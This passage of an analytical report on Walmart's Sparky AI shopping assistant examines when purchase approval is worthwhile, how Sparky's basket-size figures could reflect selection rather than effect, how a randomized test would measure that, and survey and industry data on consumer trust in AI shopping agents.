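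Whether the check is worth the trouble depends on the purchase. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has picked the wrong product, *c* the share of such mistakes that the customer would notice, *L* the cost of a mistake that gets through, and *t* the value of the time that checking takes. Approval is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

Suppose that checking an item takes a minute, which the customer values at 33 cents. For trash bags, the agent might be wrong 5% of the time, the customer might notice 90% of the mistakes, and each mistake might cost $5, including the bother. Checking would then save about 23 cents on average, less than the value of the customer's time. For "a big dinosaur", the agent might be wrong 30% of the time, and the customer might notice only half of the mistakes. If a wrong dinosaur costs $25, including some disappointment, checking saves $3.75 on average. These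 numbers are illustrative, but the gap between the two cases is wide enough that different guesses would usually lead to the same conclusion.

This suggests setting a rule for household supplies and requiring approval for gifts. Walmart's published settings don't quite allow that, because the limit depends on the amount, not the type of product. A $50 limit would cover both the trash bags and a $24.97 doll. Since each agent has its own profile, a customer could get around this by using two, one with a limit for groceries and another that needs approval for every gift.

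The calculation also assumes that customers look at what they approve. Someone who gets a request for every carton of milk may start tapping "yes" out of habit, and *c* may be close to zero when the dinosaur comes up. A rule for routine purchases could therefore make people more careful with the ones that matter.

### Whether Sparky can place an order

Walmart has not announced a spending limit for Sparky or a way for it to place an order without the customer, and in the Bernstein test Sparky could not complete a purchase unsupervised. Walmart describes Agent Profiles as a setting for the outside apps and agents that customers choose.

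Fortune (2025) reported in July that Walmart planned for Sparky to eventually put together an order of weekly essentials based on a customer's shopping habits and place it after "essentially a thumbs-up from the customer". The customer would still approve each order, though very quickly. Two months earlier, Walmart (2025) wrote that it was evaluating which actions agents could carry out alone and which still needed a person's approval.

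For now, Walmart's rules allow other companies' agents to place orders themselves, which its own agent apparently can't do. Walmart hasn't explained why. One possible reason is that if Sparky bought the wrong thing, Walmart would be in the awkward position of having both chosen the product and taken the money. If Muse made the mistake, Walmart would only have sold the product.

To turn a child's letter into a paid order without another tap, a parent would therefore have to give the list to an outside agent and set a spending limit high enough to cover it. That agent would start without the purchase history Sparky uses to fill in vague requests, and nobody would check the order against the letter before Walmart charged the card.

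## What is known about use, spending and trust

The only numbers Walmart published with the list feature are for a sample cart of nine products costing $64.21, which may not be typical. The figures its executives give investors cover Sparky as a whole.

Those figures also come too early to reflect the list feature. Walmart's most recent quarter ended on October 31, according to Associated Press' *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (2026). Walmart had announced the feature the day before, so its November 19 results can include about two days of photographed lists. Walmart reported on last year's Christmas quarter in mid-February, so the first results covering a full holiday season of lists will probably come in February 2027.

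The share of Sparky's picks that customers keep, both at checkout and after Christmas returns, would be a more useful measure than the number of photos they upload. A count of uploads would mostly show that people were curious.

### Growth in use

In February 2026, David Guggina, who runs Walmart's US business, told investors that roughly half of Walmart's app users had used Sparky (*Q4 2026 Earnings Call* transcript, 2026). That figure includes everyone who had ever tried the assistant, even once.

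Weekly active users are a better sign of habit. PYMNTS reported in May that their number had doubled in one quarter. On a November 19 call, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told analysts that US use had more than doubled from the same quarter of 2025, according to Gelonghui's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026), a short Chinese news report.

Sparky launched in June 2025, so the earlier quarter was its first full one, and a new product can double fairly easily from a low base. "Use" could mean people, conversations or questions. None of these figures is a count, so the doubling could be from one million users to two million or from ten million to twenty million.

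It is hard to tell whether growth has slowed since the spring. If the May and November figures measured the same thing, and use had only slightly more than doubled by November, nearly all of the year's growth would have come in one quarter. But "more than doubled" could mean that use tripled.

PYMNTS's *Walmart’s Secret Weapon Is the Boring Old Store* reports that Furner said better AI had raised Sparky's "intelligence and response quality" by 40% this year. This figure is unrelated to the 40% Walmart later gave for basket size.

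### What the basket figures compare

In the February call, Furner said that customers who use Sparky have an average order value, or basket size, "about 35% higher than non-Sparky customers". He repeated the comparison when an analyst asked about it. The figure is a comparison of users and non-users over the same period. Furner didn't say whether the average for Sparky users included orders they placed without its help.

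The November figure comes from Gelonghui's paraphrase of Furner, who said that customers who use Sparky find more of the products they want and have baskets that are 40% larger. The paraphrase doesn't include what those baskets were compared with, but it was most likely the same comparison as in February, with newer data.

Others have described the same figures as an effect of Sparky. The highlights of PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) give only a difference between groups, with Sparky users spending 40% more per order, but Best writes that using Sparky "has led to" the increase. The headline of Business Standard's *AI has improved basket size by 35%, says Walmart CTO Suresh Kumar* (2026) attributes a similar claim to Walmart's technology chief. Guggina had already told investors in February that using Sparky "drives" customers to build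 bigger baskets.

The baseline for the 35% figure has also changed. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* in Fortune, compares Sparky users with "the average customer", a group that includes Sparky users. Including them can greatly lower the percentage. Suppose Sparky users spend $81 per order, other customers spend $60, and each group places half of the orders. The overall average is $70.50, so Sparky users spend 35% more than other customers but only 15% more than the average customer.

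### How the gap could appear if Sparky had no effect

People choose when to use Sparky, and they probably use it more for some kinds of shopping than for others.

Suppose Walmart's customers place only planned orders, such as food and supplies for a party, which cost $120, and quick orders, such as milk and batteries, which cost $40. Suppose also that Sparky doesn't change what anyone buys, but people use it more often for planned orders because those involve more searching.

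| | Planned ($120) | Quick ($40) | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders with Sparky | 55% | 45% | $84 |
| Other orders | 25% | 75% | $60 |

Sparky orders average 0.55 × $120 + 0.45 × $40 = $84, and other orders average 0.25 × $120 + 0.75 × $40 = $60. Sparky orders are 40% larger, even though every customer would have bought the same things without Sparky.

The rise from 35% to 40% could have happened in the same way. If 51% of Sparky's orders had been planned in February and 55% in November, the gap would have grown by about that much even if Sparky hadn't improved. The list feature could widen it further, because people tend to write lists for big shopping trips. A larger gap next February would therefore be weak evidence that photographing a list makes people spend more.

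The two groups of customers may differ in other ways. The Associated Press notes that Walmart's biggest gains in market share have come from households with incomes over $100,000. If those households also use Sparky more, their larger orders would raise the average order among Sparky users. Walmart's figures don't show whether those households use it more. If Sparky instead appealed mainly to students with small budgets, a simple comparison would understate its effect.

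Sparky quite plausibly has some effect. A host who asks for help with a party may be reminded of cups, and a parent who can't find a toy by searching may find it by describing it. Guggina's explanation was that Sparky helps customers "convert with greater confidence", which in retail means that more of them buy something. But basket size measures how much people spend when they buy, so it can't show whether more of them bought.

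Comparing the same customers before and after they start using an assistant would remove some of these problems. The supermarket company Albertsons appears to have done something like this. PYMNTS's *Albertsons AI Assistants Drive Immediate 26% Basket Growth Among Early Adopters* (2026) reports that customers who begin using the company's AI shopping tools make larger purchases almost immediately. This kind of comparison accounts for some households always spending more, but not for timing. People may first try an assistant in a week when they have 12 guests coming and would have placed a larger order anyway.

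### What a randomized test would measure

Walmart could find out by hiding Sparky from a random half of its app users for a month, then comparing everyone in the two halves, including people who could see Sparky but never opened it. Because the split is random, both halves should have about the same mix of large families, wealthy households and people planning parties.

Suppose that 20% of orders in the half with Sparky involve Sparky, and that the averages are $84 and $60 as before. The average order in that half is then 0.2 × $84 + 0.8 × $60 = $64.80. The half without Sparky shows which explanation is right:

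- If Sparky has no effect, the average there is also $64.80, because people place the same orders without it.
- If Sparky causes the whole gap, the average there is $60, because the orders that rose to $84 would have been like all the others.

Even if Sparky made its users' orders 40% larger, the test would show a difference of only 8% between the two halves. A result between 0% and 8% would mean Sparky caused part of the 40% gap.

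The test should also measure each customer's total spending over the month. Someone who combines three $40 orders into one $120 order triples their basket size without spending any more. Guggina told investors that Sparky's benefits translate into "bigger baskets and greater frequency", and monthly spending would reflect both.

Walmart already runs live experiments on its ordinary search. In one, a new search model raised gross revenue by 0.50%, far less than the 40% in the Sparky comparison. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the search experiment didn't test having no search at all. Still, the result gives some idea of how small the effect of a useful improvement can be when a company measures it across all its customers.

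An estimate for Amazon is also in the low single digits. Wahba cites the consulting firm Kearney, which put the "incremental" sales from Amazon's shopping assistant at $12 billion last year, or 2% of its business. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without the assistant, so the estimate depends on how Kearney worked out what customers would have bought anyway.

To test the list feature, Walmart could randomly offer the photo option to some Sparky users and not to others. Results worth comparing include how much people spend, how long they take to check out, how many products they swap, and how many they return in January.

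### Whether a larger basket is good for the shopper

If Sparky does make orders larger, the benefit to the customer depends on what the extra money buys. Suppose an order rises from $60 to $84. The extra $24 helps the parent if it pays for batteries they would otherwise have had to go out for on Christmas morning, but the parent may gain nothing if it pays for a more expensive version of the same doll.

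Larger orders can also save customers money, because someone who shops once instead of three times may pay fewer delivery charges and avoid the fee on small orders. Furner attributes the November figure to customers finding more of what they want, which would also benefit them if true.

A customer who photographs a list has already decided how many things to buy. Sparky can then raise the total mainly by choosing more expensive or larger products, or by adding something, as it may have done with the napkins in Walmart's example. Suppose a parent photographs a list of six gifts and expects to spend about $20 on each. If Sparky chooses six products at $28, the cart costs $168 instead of $120, which is 40% more. The parent is then over budget, even if all six products match the list.

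This matters most to families with little to spare, who may be unable to pay a bill in January if they place a larger order in December. In the February call, Furner said that households earning less than $50,000 were stretched and that some were living paycheck to paycheck.

A good shopping assistant could make baskets smaller by finding lower prices. Bruce Winder, a retail analyst whom Marano interviewed about the Canadian launch, expects many people to find Sparky useful for "showing best price options" in a weak economy. If Sparky found a $12 set of plates for a customer who would otherwise have paid $16.99, the customer would be better off and the basket would shrink by $4.99. By Walmart's usual measure, that would be a worse result. Walmart also earns money from advertising, so it has another reason to want customers to see more products.

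A fairer measure for shoppers would be the cost of the same list with and without Sparky. Researchers could give volunteers identical lists and budgets, have half use Sparky and half shop by searching, and then compare what each group paid, how long the shopping took, and how happy the shoppers and, for gifts, the children were with the products.

### How far people trust AI to shop

According to Wahba's article of November 27, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. The figures appear in a photo caption, without a sample size, a survey date or the wording of the questions. They are a rough guide, and a different question could have produced quite different numbers. Some people might take "handle transactions" to mean an agent that spends money unsupervised, while others might think of a saved credit card.

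If both figures come from the same survey, at least 31% of adults have used AI for shopping but don't trust it with a transaction. The share could be higher, since some people who trust AI with a transaction may never have used it to shop.

Neither figure quite fits Sparky's list feature. Asking a chatbot for gift ideas would count as a shopping task but requires very little trust, whereas letting an agent pay requires a lot. Customers who photograph a list trust Sparky to pick the products but still place the order themselves. Many people who don't want AI to spend their money might be happy with that, so the share who would be comfortable with the feature may well lie somewhere between 23% and 54%.

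A test this fall by the payment company Visa suggests that some caution is reasonable. Wahba reports that Visa told 22 personal AI agents to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the 330 trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs or at least a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an important question, such as whether the TV had to work well for games.

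A child's wish list often leaves out details like that. If an agent had a 57% chance of getting each gift right, independently of the others, it would get all three gifts on a list right about 19% of the time. Sparky might do better, since it has information about Walmart's products and may have the customer's purchase history. It would almost certainly choose trash bags more accurately than Visa's agents chose laptops.

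#### Shoppers in Ottawa

Marano spoke to shoppers in Ottawa the day after Sparky launched in Canada. Lucie LeVasseur worried about what the software would collect and said it would be "scary" if that included financial or personal information. She and her husband, Pierre, had been through a scam before. Pierre was resigned to the technology and compared it to having a computer, something people have to learn.

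Nathalia Monteiro was more enthusiastic. She already uses AI to find recipes and work out the ingredients, and she liked the idea of Sparky recommending the best brands for a recipe. Relying on those recommendations would take a good deal of trust, because Walmart also sells advertising to brands.

A few people outside one store can't show how common these views are, but their comments do show that "trust" covers different things. LeVasseur was concerned about her data, while Monteiro was thinking about the quality of the recommendations, so a very accurate Sparky or a strict privacy policy would each address only one of these concerns.

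Walmart Canada's privacy policy gives some basis for LeVasseur's concern. According to Marano, it allows the company to collect purchase history, online activity and payment details, and to use personal information for recommendations and advertising. But the policy doesn't show that Sparky has access to all of this information.

Winder thought a retailer's own assistant might have more accurate product information than other AI tools, which can show old prices or products that are no longer available. He still advised shoppers to check before they buy.

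### Visits from AI and purchases by AI

News about AI and holiday shopping often lumps together AI-referred visits and purchases by AI. An AI-referred visit is one in which someone follows a link from an assistant such as ChatGPT to a store's website, where they may buy something in the usual way or leave. In a purchase by AI, the software places the order itself.

| What happens | AI-referred visit? | Purchase by AI? |
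|---|---|---|
| A parent asks ChatGPT about toy dinosaurs, follows a link to a store and buys one | Yes | No |
| A parent asks ChatGPT for ideas and later drives to the store | No | No |
| A parent photographs a list for Sparky in Walmart's app and checks out | No | No |
| Meta's Muse orders a bike through Walmart's Agent Gateway, within a spending limit | Probably not | Yes |

Sparky's list feature therefore counts as neither, even if it becomes popular, because the parent is already in Walmart's app when Sparky fills the cart, and it is the parent who places the order.

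AI-referred visits to retail sites are growing fast but are still rare. Wahba cites Emarketer research that found 393% more of these visits to US retail sites in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or nearly five times as many. A November analysis by the consulting firm Bain found that AI assistants still accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. For example, if a store's AI-referred visits rose from 1,000 to 4,930 a month, out of a million visits in all, they would still make up only about 0.5% of its traffic.

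AI's share of visits doesn't show its share of sales, because people who arrive from an assistant may buy more or less often than other visitors. The National Retail Federation forecasts more than $1 trillion in US holiday sales this year, but that includes sales in physical stores, so taking 1% of it would not give a reliable $10 billion estimate of sales from AI.

Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of the company's sales. Michael Bender of Kohl's said much the same in October, and added that shoppers who used agents spent more than average. That comparison has the same weakness as Walmart's, since people who use an agent may already have planned to spend more.

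Wahba's article came out on Black Friday, so its figures cover the months before the holiday weekend. He expected the 2026 season to be "more dress rehearsal than debut" for AI agents. Sales figures for the weekend itself depend on how broadly AI's role is defined. An estimate of sales that AI "influenced" could include a purchase by a shopper who read one AI-written summary of reviews and did everything else alone.

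Web traffic data could also miss some purchases made by AI, since an order placed through Walmart's Gateway might not appear as a visit. Walmart should be able to count these orders precisely from its Agent Profiles.
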